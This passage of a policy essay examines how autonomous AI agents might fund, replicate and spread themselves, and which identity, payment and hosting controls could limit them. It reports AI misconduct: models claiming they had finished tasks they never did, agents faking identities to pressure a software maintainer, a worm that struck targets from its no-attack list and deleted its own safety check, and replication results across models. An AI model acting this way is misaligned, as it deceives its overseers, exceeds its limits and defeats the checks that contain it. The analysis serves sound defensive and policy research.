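People don't weigh risks as carefully as the calculation assumes. Many would avoid even a small risk of prison or financial ruin, and some would obey the law because it is the law. Others would never consider the penalty, such as the person who launched ChaosGPT as a stunt, or a deployer who doesn't expect the agent to do any harm. Deterrence also depends on how much an agent can earn. The agents in the real-business trials mostly lost money, so an expected penalty of $10,000 would outweigh any likely profit today. If agents become good at business,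 the same penalty will deter less.

Developers are much easier to deter. A company that releases a leading model usually puts its name on it, so investigators know who is responsible. SB 1047 capped the penalty for a first violation at $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, and a 20 percent chance of paying that is an expected cost of $2 million. This is a good argument for placing duties on developers, but only where a court can reach them. A California penalty might do little to deter a foreign company with no business in the state.

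### Where laws on use work

Laws that regulate use work best on companies with a known name, assets and customers. A retailer that runs an agent to buy stock and bill customers cannot escape responsibility for it, because it signed the contracts, holds the bank account and wants to keep trading. If the law required a spending limit and a person in charge of the agent, the retailer's lawyers and insurers would probably insist on both.

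California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows how far existing law may reach. The complaint relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisances instead of SB 53. OpenAI had both developed the models and run the agents, so the state did not have to decide which role made it responsible. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct at issue. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Neither case requires a court to rule on open weights, because OpenAI controls its own models.

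The law can also regulate businesses that run open-weight models for other people. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. That would cover companies like the one that sells access to a model with its refusals removed, which has to advertise and collect payments. It would not cover a deployer who runs the model on hardware at home. In that case, the easiest companies to regulate may be those that provide the agent's payment services, accounts and extra computing, if the agent needs them.

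## RepliBench: testing whether agents can get accounts, money and servers

Companies that sell computing, accounts and payment services can stop an agent only if it needs their services and cannot fool them. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tested how well leading models could carry out the steps an agent would need to take to keep running without a human sponsor.

### What RepliBench tested

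The institute started from the outcome that worried it, an agent copying itself across the internet, and worked backwards to four abilities the agent would need. It would have to obtain a model's weights, obtain money or computing power, set up a copy of itself on a new machine, and persist, meaning keep its access to that machine and stay out of human control for a long time. The institute divided these abilities into 20 families of tasks, such as signing up for a cloud account. It gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

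The agents worked in a sealed environment that simulated outside services wherever possible. For example, an agent signing up for an Amazon cloud account went through simulated email and text-message checks. Simulated services presumably have weaker defenses against automated programs than real ones do.

RepliBench scored models by "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, this is

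```
1 − (1 − p)^10
```

which reaches 50 percent when p is about 6.7 percent. A model could therefore fail 13 attempts out of 14 at a task and still score above 50 percent. That is a sensible measure for an agent that can keep trying, but it flatters one that would lose its account or its money after the first mistake.

The institute also tested each step separately. If a model cannot do a necessary step, it probably cannot replicate. But a model that can do every step might still fail to do them in sequence.

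### The results in 2025

The institute tested seven leading models. The best model scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) identifies the best model as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also lost money running Anthropic's office shop.

Models did well at tasks with well-defined interfaces. They navigated cloud providers' websites, rented servers of a suitable size and made cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But all of them failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photo of an ID. The institute concluded that agents would have great difficulty using the traditional financial system "without human enablers". The models also struggled to set up copies that would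 keep running, and to extract weights from realistically protected servers.

These scores are out of date. At the time, the institute already expected models to do much better on the identity check soon, because image generators had improved since the test. Some failures also did not reflect a lack of ability. Some models said they had finished a task without doing anything, and others noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue. A deployer could train an open-weight model not to refuse, and would already have the weights, so the agent would not need to steal them.

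### Measurements since then

By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. Models were still better at getting money and computing power than at copying themselves and persisting. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. It estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the leaders in general ability. If the same gap applies to these tasks, open models reached the 60 percent level by about spring 2026.

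Both open and hosted models had trouble with persistence. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could make a working copy of itself that lasted and ran in different computing environments. The obstacles it found included keeping track of earlier context and making decisions in groups of agents.

An agent that sustains itself must also work for a long time without going wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures this by how long a software task would take a human if the model succeeds at it half the time. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes in 2025, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) placed far below the weeks-long level thought necessary for autonomous replication. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's later result for Claude Mythos Preview, which was at least 16 hours and near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Sixteen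 hours is two working days, still short of several weeks, but the test can no longer measure how far short the best models fall.

Newer experiments test the whole copying sequence in a single run. Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and install a model there. (A later section covers agents that take computers instead of renting them.) The table shows how often the new copy answered requests, excluding runs where the agent refused.

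| Model | Weights | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Hosted | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Hosted | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Hosted | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Hosted | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Hosted | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 33% |

The hosted models installed Qwen's public weights because they had no access to their own. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so its trained refusals had some effect while they were in place. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B took 2 hours and 41 minutes to produce a chain of three copies on machines in different countries, without human help after the first prompt.

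These machines had no layers of defense, and a security specialist in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* objected that the test environment was unrealistically easy. A run also counted as a success as soon as the copy responded, so we cannot tell from the rates whether a copy would survive for a week.

The most recent figures come from Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), GLM-5.2 had to spread a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, across an isolated network. It reached all eight machines in four trials and seven in the fifth. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes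 that the researchers had removed some security steps. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected such models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Copying was among agents' weakest abilities in 2025, but it no longer looks like the main obstacle, at least on poorly defended machines. However, neither experiment required an agent to open an account, pass an identity check or earn enough to cover its running costs.

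### METR's "rogue replication" analysis

In 2024, METR analyzed what could happen if agents managed all of these steps, a scenario it called "rogue replication". The scenario begins when weights leave their developer's control through theft, a leak or an open release. Agents running on those weights then operate without human control, make money, spend it on computing power and start more copies of themselves. If they also evade shutdown, they could grow into a large population able to do serious harm.

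METR found no decisive barrier to that growth once agents are capable enough. It thought they could raise money through online scams, for example, and obtain processors without depending on the largest cloud companies. It also expected the authorities to struggle against a population spread over many hidden groups of machines. Investigators would have to find each group, possibly under a different name and in a different country, and the agents in any group they missed could start copying themselves again.

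Money matters a great deal to this argument. Suppose each agent earns i dollars a month, costs c dollars to run and needs k dollars to set up another copy. If i is less than c, the agent eventually runs out of money unless somebody supports it. If i is greater, it can pay for b = (i − c)/k new copies a month. Let s be the share of all copies that companies and police shut down each month. The population is then multiplied every month by

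```
(1 + b) · (1 − s)
```

The population of agents shrinks only if s, the share shut down each month, is greater than b/(1 + b), where b is the number of new copies each agent can fund per month. An agent that earns $300 a month, costs $200 to run and needs $100 for a new copy can double its numbers every month, so defenders would have to shut down more than half of the copies each month. If its income fell to $220, they would have to shut down just over a sixth. Sami, the agent that earned $50 while spending $2,370, would have died out even if nobody had shut it down.

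The formula probably overstates growth in one respect, because agents in a large population would compete for the same customers or victims, so each would earn less. It may also understate how hard the agents would be to shut down, because the last copies would be the best hidden. Agents that take over other people's devices would avoid most computing costs. Zhou and Freeman think a population running on cheap household devices might double in days, which is slow for malware, but would have no central point to switch off. Anthropic advises making systems harder to infect and preparing for a world where such agents "are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

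A May 2026 METR report, discussed by the podcast host Robert Wiblin, found that agents inside four AI companies could start small rogue deployments. Those agents would use their company's computers, so they would need no account or payment, but the company could still find them and switch them off.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Skeptics think early attempts will fail publicly. An agent has to get past sign-up forms, CAPTCHAs, and fraud checks that companies have been improving for years. It is unlikely to overcome all of these at once, and defenders can learn from each failure. Agents that succeed may all depend on the same method, so one company could stop many of them by blocking it.

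There is some evidence for this. Writing platforms closed Sami's accounts, and email providers cut off the agent that sent too many sales messages. Specialists quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights across a monitored company network would look suspicious. That objection is good for agents that break into companies, but weaker for an agent on a rented server, where downloading a public model is normal customer behavior.

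The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that went wrong in July 2026. The agents had access to the live internet, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the institute's account of the most serious case, in which an agent created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a software project to approve malicious code. The sign-up checks it met evidently did not stop it from signing up.

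The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. This supports the skeptics' view that failures will be visible, but the people who noticed this one owned the machines and wanted the agents to stop. A deployer who wants an agent to keep running will not report it, and outsiders may see only a strange account or a dubious invoice.

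Such incidents also make it harder to find out how well real defenses work. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Testing on simulated companies is safer, but it can't show whether a real bank or cloud provider would turn the agent away.

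### When a person passes the check

RepliBench measured what an agent can do alone. That is the right test for an agent that has escaped from its developer, but someone who deliberately sets an agent to earn as much as it can is able to help it. Every model failed the identity check in 2025, but this person could pass it in a few minutes by showing their own face and ID, then give the agent the password. The agents in the business trials by Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs also started with bank accounts.

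Let aᵢ be the agent's chance of completing step i, given that the earlier steps have worked, and hᵢ the deployer's chance. If the agent works alone, its chance of success is the product of all the aᵢ. If the deployer takes over every step it is better at, the chance becomes the product of the larger of aᵢ and hᵢ at each step. Suppose an agent has a 60 percent chance at each of three steps and no chance at the identity check. It always fails alone, but succeeds 22 percent of the time (0.6³) with a deployer who passes the check. If the deployer can also reliably do two of the other steps, such as downloading the weights and setting up the first server, the chance rises to 60 percent.

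The institute suggests that failure on RepliBench could support a developer's argument that a model is safe because it cannot replicate itself. For an open-weight model, that argument should also address the possibility that a person helps by opening the accounts, paying the first month's server rent and restarting the agent when it crashes.

A human helper is less useful to the dispersed population of agents METR described. One person can open a limited number of accounts before a provider becomes suspicious, and a provider that finds one account can close the others under the same name. To spread widely through rented servers, the agents would need many helpers, false identities or providers that do not ask for identification.

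A deployer who passes the identity check honestly also leaves his name with the company. The man in the earlier example, who started an agent and stopped monitoring it, would be much easier to trace if he had shown his passport to the company renting him the server. Identity checks may do little to keep an agent offline when someone is willing to deploy it, but the authorities can use them to find out whom to hold responsible. Services such as Conway Cloud don't check identity, so the authorities can't get a deployer's name from them this way.

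## Identity checks on cloud computing and payments

Identity checks can help the authorities find a deployer, and they could also make it harder for an agent to support itself or spread. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for agents to last without a human sponsor. Their expected revenue must cover their operating costs, and new copies must start faster than people shut old ones down.

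### Two conditions and what can change them

The first condition is:

```
E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry
```

E[R] is an agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The agent's costs over the same period are model calls (C_inf), outside tools (C_tool), rented servers and storage (C_cloud), payment fees (C_tx) and failed attempts (C_retry).

Two figures cited by Qu and colleagues suggest how small an agent's profit margin can be. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its M2.5 model could run for about $1 an hour in some configurations, or $168 a week. Luis Benavides reported on an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If that agent had run on M2.5 with no other costs, it would have made a profit of about $32, and a 20 percent rise in costs would have caused a small loss. So a control can bankrupt an agent without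 cutting it off from computing, by forcing it to buy from a more expensive seller. This will work less well if agents get better at business. Qu and colleagues also point out that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow line of work, or only some of the time.

The second condition is:

```
λ_spawn > λ_takedown
```

Here λ_spawn is the number of new copies that each existing copy starts per day, and λ_takedown is the number of shutdowns per copy per day. If both stay constant, the population after t days is its starting size multiplied by

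```
e^((λ_spawn − λ_takedown) · t)
```

At 0.3 starts and 0.2 shutdowns per copy per day, the population grows at a rate of 0.1 per day and doubles in about seven days (ln 2 / 0.1 ≈ 6.9). If identity checks cut starts to 0.1, the population shrinks at the same rate and halves in about seven days. After 30 days, 1,000 copies would become about 20,000 in the first case and about 50 in the second.

A check can be worth having even if many agents get past it. With these invented rates, the population shrinks once the check blocks more than a third of new starts.

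| Control | Term it acts on |
|---|---|
| A cloud company refuses customers without identification | Lowers λ_spawn, and raises C_cloud if the agent has to use more expensive hosts |
| A cloud company closes every account under an exposed name | Raises λ_takedown |
| A bank or card processor refuses the agent | Lowers E[R], because fewer customers can pay it |
| A token issuer freezes the agent's money | Lowers λ_spawn, because the agent cannot pay for new copies |
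| A website adds tests that try to keep out automated users | Raises C_retry, and may lower λ_spawn |
| A model provider cuts the agent off | Raises C_inf if the replacement model costs more |

An agent doesn't need to pay for itself or have copies if its deployer is willing to pay its bills and restart it. If an agent pays for itself but has no copies, its host can switch it off however much money it has. Qu and colleagues call this the choke point of a self-funding agent.

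### Checks on cloud customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies selling computing for advanced AI development to identify their customers. They modeled the proposal on anti-money-laundering rules for banks (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026).

In a broader proposal, *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that cloud companies could protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify customers and their activities, and cut off those who break the rules. One of their examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm.

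According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud company can probably use the billing records and basic data on hardware use it already has to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing the job has used. To find out what the model is doing, the company would also need access to the customer's code and data, or new techniques that let customers prove facts about a job without revealing everything else.

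In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took up part of this idea in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required US companies that rent out servers and storage to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and to make foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with hacking.

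The department was concerned that a hacker can rent a server under a temporary registration, use it for an attack and quickly move to another. Resellers make this easier if they don't record who their customers are. The draft therefore also let the government restrict accounts for particular foreign customers, or for customers in a country with many offenders.

The rule does not appear to have taken effect. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* lists nothing after the public consultation closed on April 29, 2024. Ansari notes that the government has revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks rest mainly on a 2021 order, so the revocation did not by itself remove their legal basis.

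### Why rules for large training runs miss agents

Heim and colleagues designed their scheme for customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. At $1 an hour, running one agent for a year costs $8,760, so $10 million would keep more than 1,100 agents running for a year. Each could be under a different name at a different company.

Some agents need almost no AI hardware of their own, because a goal loop can run on a cheap server and use model calls bought from another company. Heim and colleagues' scheme does not cover companies that sell access to ready-made models, although they suggest that similar measures could apply to those companies.

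The US draft rule emphasized AI training, but only its reporting duty depended on training a large model. Its identity check applied to foreign customers' accounts in general, so it would have covered a foreign deployer renting one small server. It would not have required the same verification of Americans, although providers would have had to ask every customer something to find out which ones were foreign.

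Lawmakers could extend identity checks to everyone who runs a model, but this is harder than checking customers who train one. Ansari points out that training customers are usually large and identifiable and commit to long jobs, while running models involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software. A shop's customer-service program and a maximizing agent can both send thousands of requests a day, so checking each customer once, when they open an account, seems more practical than trying to recognize agents by their traffic.

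Companies would still object to the cost. The Commerce Department received 21 comments when it first asked for them in 2021, and most commenters who discussed the effect on providers expected a burden. Cloud companies said they had no uniform set of customer data but normally asked for an email address and a way to pay. Some commenters thought the rule would fail anyway because skilled attackers know how to avoid identity checks. That objection is stronger against a rule meant to stop foreign hackers than against one meant to reduce the number of agents, since checks can reduce that number even if skilled deployers evade them.

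### Which payments and credentials identify a person

If a cloud company asks only for an email address and a payment, how much it knows about the customer depends on how the customer pays. The table also includes credentials that an agent might have to show before a company will deal with it.

| Payment or credential | How it works | Does it identify the human behind the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account or card | A financial company holds or moves the money | Yes, to the financial company |
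| Stablecoin wallet | Whoever has the cryptographic key can spend the tokens | Not by itself |
| x402 | A website quotes a price to a program, which pays at once | No |
| AP2 | A user signs a mandate that tells a seller what the agent may buy | Only if someone has verified who holds the signing key |
| ERC-8004 registry | A public list describes agents and their reputations | No |
| Commercial agent identity | A company links each agent to a verified person or organization | Yes, to the company running the system |
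| China's national system | Two state bodies each hold half of the link between agent and person | Yes, but only when someone combines the halves |
| Proof of personhood | A credential shows that its holder is human | No |

International standards against money laundering require banks to verify identities, keep records and act against illegal transfers, so a card payment can lead to a name even if the cloud company never checked one. Leading models failed a simulated identity check in 2025, but an agent could get help from a person other than its deployer. Qu and colleagues describe RentaHuman, a site where agents can hire people for physical tasks. If someone hired this way opened a bank account for an agent, the bank would have that person's name rather than the deployer's.

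#### Stablecoins and x402

Stablecoin payments don't have to go through a bank. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that US financial rules apply mainly to businesses that exchange tokens for ordinary money, not to people who only hold or spend them. An agent that earns stablecoins and uses them to rent servers may never deal with such a business. Automaton, described earlier, can already pay its host this way, and Qu and colleagues list other services that sell model calls for cryptocurrency.

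A deployer who wants to spend the profits as dollars will usually have to go through an exchange. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the money when an agent copies itself. All the copies can share a wallet with the deployer, each can keep its own wallet and pay the deployer a share of its surplus, or each can be financially independent. They expect the first two arrangements to appear earlier because those let the deployer profit. Those two also leave a trail of payments leading to him.

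Some companies can stop stablecoin payments without knowing who is behind them. Allen and colleagues report that Circle and Tether, which issue major stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests. One freeze stops all copies of an agent from spending if they share a wallet, but the issuer has to find every wallet if each copy has its own. An agent could avoid a freeze by holding a different kind of token, though many of those change in value so much that it would be hard to budget for future server costs.

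The x402 protocol, named after the web status code for "payment required", makes such payments easy for software. When an agent requests a paid service, the server replies with a price and machine-readable payment instructions, and the agent pays and sends the request again. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* that the buyer and seller don't need an existing billing relationship. A seller could still demand identification, but the payment itself doesn't include it. In early 2026 x402 had some users, including Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that started it.

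#### Signed permission to spend

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) instead helps a seller verify that a user authorized an agent's purchase. The user signs a mandate with a cryptographic key, and the seller checks the signature. Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted version of AP2 in early 2026.

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes a stricter design based on the same idea. A user might sign a credential that lets an agent spend up to 5 ether, a cryptocurrency, per day on cloud services. A program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, controls the agent's wallet and rejects any payment outside the user's limits, even if an attacker has taken over the agent.

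Unlike a limit written into the scaffold, this spending cap does not depend on the model or the agent's own software. However, the deployer sets the cap and can sign a new one. The design protects a deployer from her agent and a seller from unauthorized orders, but it does not protect the public from a deployer who wants the agent to spend without limit. To protect the public, a host or regulator would need to insist on a cap that the deployer could not raise alone.

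Acharya expects the credential to show which user or organization an agent represents. The credential proves that the holder of a particular key gave permission, but anyone can create a key, so somebody still has to verify who owns it.

### Credentials for agents and people

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum network. A buyer could use it to find an agent and read what others have reported about it. Allen and colleagues caution that a blockchain preserves such claims but does not make them true, and that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. A deployer can presumably abandon an agent with a bad record and register another.

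Companies such as Okta and Ping Identity link every agent to a verified sponsor. People harmed by an agent can then pursue its sponsor, but the link can also reveal the sponsor's identity to the platforms where the agent works. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system intended to avoid revealing it. Several of the researchers work for the organizations behind the system, which was planned for public launch in the third quarter of 2026.

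In this system, a person proves their identity once and then links each agent to it. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agents they have. The State Information Center, another government body, can connect the agent to a pseudonym but not to a name. A shop dealing with the agent learns only that a verified person is behind it. A legal authority has to obtain records from both bodies to identify that person.

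He and colleagues argue that monitoring, reputation and preventive limits are all useful, but that none of them gives a victim a person to sue. In their system, services that need accountability check an agent's credential at each call, while others can accept agents without one. This would help the victims of the abandoned agent discussed earlier, who had no obvious defendant, if the services it used had required a credential linking it to a person. He and colleagues acknowledge that the person named might have lent their identity to the real deployer.

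The privacy protection depends on institutions rather than mathematics. He and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to compel both bodies can identify anyone, but argue that involving two agencies at least leaves a record of the request. That record may restrain an official accountable to a court, but it would do much less if nobody independent can see it.

They contrast this with the European Union's digital identity wallet, which lets users choose which facts about themselves to disclose in each interaction. A seller might learn the deployer's name or only a narrower fact. Users have more control than in the Chinese system, but a seller who wants to be able to hold someone responsible has to ask for enough information at the start.

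Proof-of-personhood credentials disclose even less. Allen and colleagues mention World, a blockchain-based identity project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, as an example of how identity systems might also distinguish people from AI. If each person could get only one credential, and each cloud account required a different one, a thousand copies of an agent would need the credentials of a thousand people. This could greatly lower λ_spawn without revealing who those people were. But a deployer could still use his own credential to open an account for one maximizing agent, and the credential would not help the police find him afterwards.

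### Which controls survive changes to the model

A cloud company that knows its customer can do more than close the account. Ansari reviewed twenty controls that companies could apply when people use a model. Six monitor use, seven restrict it, and seven verify what is running or what it has done. Large AI providers already sell at least the basic technology for fifteen of the twenty.

Ansari then rated the controls against opponents of low, medium and high capability. An opponent could be the model's developer, the operator serving it, a user, or someone who modifies it. Thirteen of the twenty controls were adequate against a low-capability user, but only three against a high-capability one. No control was adequate against a state-level operator, which can run the model on its own machines.

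The controls below matter most for someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model.

| Control | Against a medium-capability modifier | Against a high-capability modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the model's output | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Rules on which actions an agent may take | Partial | Inadequate |
| Isolating the agent's tools from other systems | Partial | Inadequate |
| An off-switch | Partial | Inadequate |
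| Sealed hardware that proves which model is running | Adequate | Partial |
| Reports of tests on the model | Adequate | Adequate |

Fine-tuning cannot stop a cloud company from unplugging a server, but the off-switch rating does not reflect this. Ansari deliberately rated each restriction as a whole, including the parts that rely on the model's cooperation, and gave no credit for parts outside the model that would survive fine-tuning. In practice, whether a part survives depends on who controls it. Fine-tuning does not remove a permission check in the surrounding software unless the person modifying the model also controls that software, and it does not affect a cloud company's separate content filter, usage limits or power to suspend an account.

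The rating in the last row of the table is too generous. Ansari flags it for reconsideration, noting that a capable modifier could skip the tests, submit a different model or report only the good results. Sealed hardware is more promising because a host could require proof that a customer was running an approved, unmodified model. Google sells some of the necessary infrastructure, but none of the providers in the review offered such proof through its model service. All these ratings are judgments rather than results of attacks on the controls. A second person rated seven of the controls for readiness and gave five of them the same rating as the first rater.

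A deployer who uses her own computer has no outside host to apply such controls. Ansari finds that there is no shared way to monitor a model running there, and suggests controlling the hardware itself. Export controls on chips are one form of this.

### Privacy, exclusion and surveillance

Checking a customer's passport when they open an account reveals less about them than reading everything they ask a model to do. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and finds that the legal basis for such monitoring is unsettled. People tell models about their health, work and politics, so a record linking these requests to a verified name would tempt thieves and governments. A host that wanted only to limit runaway agents could keep the name and payment records but not the requests.

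Even a simple check would exclude some people. Someone without an accepted identity document could lose access to cloud computing. Under the US draft rule, customers in a whole country could have faced restrictions because of what others there had done. He and colleagues add that small businesses have good reasons not to reveal themselves to every platform their agents use, since platforms can exploit that information. These burdens would fall mostly on people who have never run a harmful agent. Checks are easier to justify for a large rental, or for an account that can start many servers automatically, than for every $5 server.

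### Hosts that do not check

Heim and colleagues warned that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight, and that their scheme would depend on many countries adopting it. Commenters on the US proposal similarly predicted that some foreign customers would switch to foreign providers. Agents also might not need a cloud company. Allen and colleagues describe networks on which individuals rent out their graphics processors, sometimes for much less than a cloud company charges.

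Even a few hosts that don't check identity could matter a lot. Suppose 900 copies of an agent run on hosts that check identity, and their number halves every week. Another 100 run on hosts that don't, and their number doubles every week. The total falls from 1,000 to 625 after two weeks, but exceeds 1,600 after four. In practice, hosts without checks might run out of space or raise their prices, which would slow the growth. Still, wider adoption of a modest check would probably achieve more than a very strict check at the largest companies.

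### A wallet does not run a server

Allen and colleagues dispute the claim, often made by promoters of cryptocurrency wallets for agents, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. They argue that it only automates payment. The agent can buy things without asking a person each time, but its model and scaffold still run on somebody's computer, and whoever operates that computer can switch it off, even if the hardware is sealed.

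Qu and colleagues answer that an agent can spread copies across several hosts and countries, so that losing one copy does little damage. They argue that "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence". They are probably right that controls cannot stop every such agent, but the number of agents matters a great deal. Fifty agents sending false invoices do much less harm than 20,000 and are easier for investigators to trace.

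The reply from Allen and colleagues is strongest when someone other than the deployer hosts the agent. A cloud company has little reason to protect a customer's agent once it learns that the agent is cheating people, and a court can order the company to act. When the deployer runs the agent at home, the remaining controls apply to the agent's dealings with others. To take card payments, for example, the agent still needs an account with a company that checks identity.

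## The Toronto worm experiment: an agent that needs no account or payment

Identity checks and payment controls work only on agents that buy what they need. A computer worm, a program that copies itself between machines without permission, runs on computers that other people have paid for. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that used an open-weight language model to choose its next steps (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). Nicolas Papernot, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Toronto, led the team.

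### Fifteen runs on an isolated network

The team set up 33 virtual machines (simulated computers running on the lab's own hardware) to resemble a company's network of servers, workstations and smaller devices such as cameras and printers. The researchers planted at least one security weakness on every machine. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from an attacking machine and left it to run for seven days.

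The worm used no outside AI service. Its model came out in 2025 and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* explains that the team wanted to study the smaller models that anyone can download and modify. Guan and colleagues did not name the model. They used it without fine-tuning or any other change, and any refusals its developer had trained into it did not stop the worm. Like the goal loops described earlier, the worm required only an unmodified model and the software around it.

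On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities per run, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines (70 percent of the network) and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (62 percent). The copies made further copies, for up to seven generations.

Only 306 of the 954 attempts across all the runs, about 32 percent, ended with a new copy running. The worm still reached most of the network because when one copy failed on a machine, another could try again.

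Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The researchers supplied published information about these flaws while the worm was running, and 41 of 67 attempts on those machines succeeded. Like the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, the model could use information from the prompt that was missing from its training.

Earlier evaluators had dismissed models of this size as too weak for such attacks. Guan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to better software around the model. A developer that tests a model in a simple scaffold before publishing it may therefore underestimate what people can do with it later.

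### Controls that no longer apply

The worm never sent requests to the developer of its model, so the developer could not refuse service. The worm also had no cloud account for a company to close and made no payments for a bank or token issuer to block. Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls at AI companies would do nothing to stop such a worm.

A copy of the worm also doesn't need to earn money to keep running, because the owners of the captured machines pay for the hardware and electricity. Sami, the agent that earned $50 in 79 days, could have kept running under those conditions. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, who did early work on whether agents could copy themselves and gather resources, warned that placing bounds on a system may become much harder once it can do so.

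Laws on use still apply, so someone whose agent is otherwise legal takes on a serious new risk by letting it steal computing power. A person running an online shop has little reason to do that when a server costs a few dollars a month. Stolen computing power is more attractive to people who are already committing crimes, and it could also sustain an agent that nobody controls. Arresting the person who released a worm does not stop its copies.

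The limits in the worm's own code also failed. The researchers had included a list of machines it was not allowed to attack, but at various points the worm removed its next target from the list. In early experiments it also edited out a faulty safety check that stopped some of its copies from starting. With Automaton, the worry was that a deployer would delete the rules, but here the agent did so itself. Neither change let the worm out of the lab, because the controls that confined it ran on the underlying hardware, outside the virtual machines. Guan and colleagues recommend never relying on code that an agent controls to confine that agent.

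### Would switching off one machine stop it?

Guan and colleagues describe the worm as fully decentralized, with no single point that defenders could take offline to stop its spread. The 15 main runs did not test this. The team had only 30 graphics processors for all the runs, so it kept the model on a shared pool outside the simulated network. Each copy sent its requests back through the chain of earlier copies to the first attacking machine, which passed them to the pool. Switching off that first machine would have cut off every copy's access to the model.

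The researchers tested the missing step separately on the five machines meant to have graphics processors. Given the administrator passwords, the worm had to copy itself to each machine and get the model running there. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. When a copy only had to start and could use a model running elsewhere, 30 of 32 attempts succeeded. Both parts of the design therefore work, but the researchers did not show a worm surviving for a week entirely on machines it had captured. Their statement that self-sustaining AI threats "are no longer theoretical" goes slightly further than this evidence supports.

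The shared pool also makes it hard to say how fast a real worm would spread. In the experiment, the worm infected machines at a steady rate at first and took about five days to reach half the network. The researchers attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of model calls needed for each target. The pool probably contributed too, since it gave each run about ten simultaneous requests on average, however many machines the worm held. A real worm that captured more processors as it spread might speed up, while one that began with a single processor could be slower at the start.

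One run showed that a shutdown has to reach every copy of the worm. The researchers had mistakenly packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm, and they excluded the run from the results. After 80 hours they shut down the copies by hand but missed one, and it spread through the network again. If a cleanup independently has a 95 percent chance of finding each infected machine, the chance of finding all of them when there are 20 is 36 percent (0.95²⁰).

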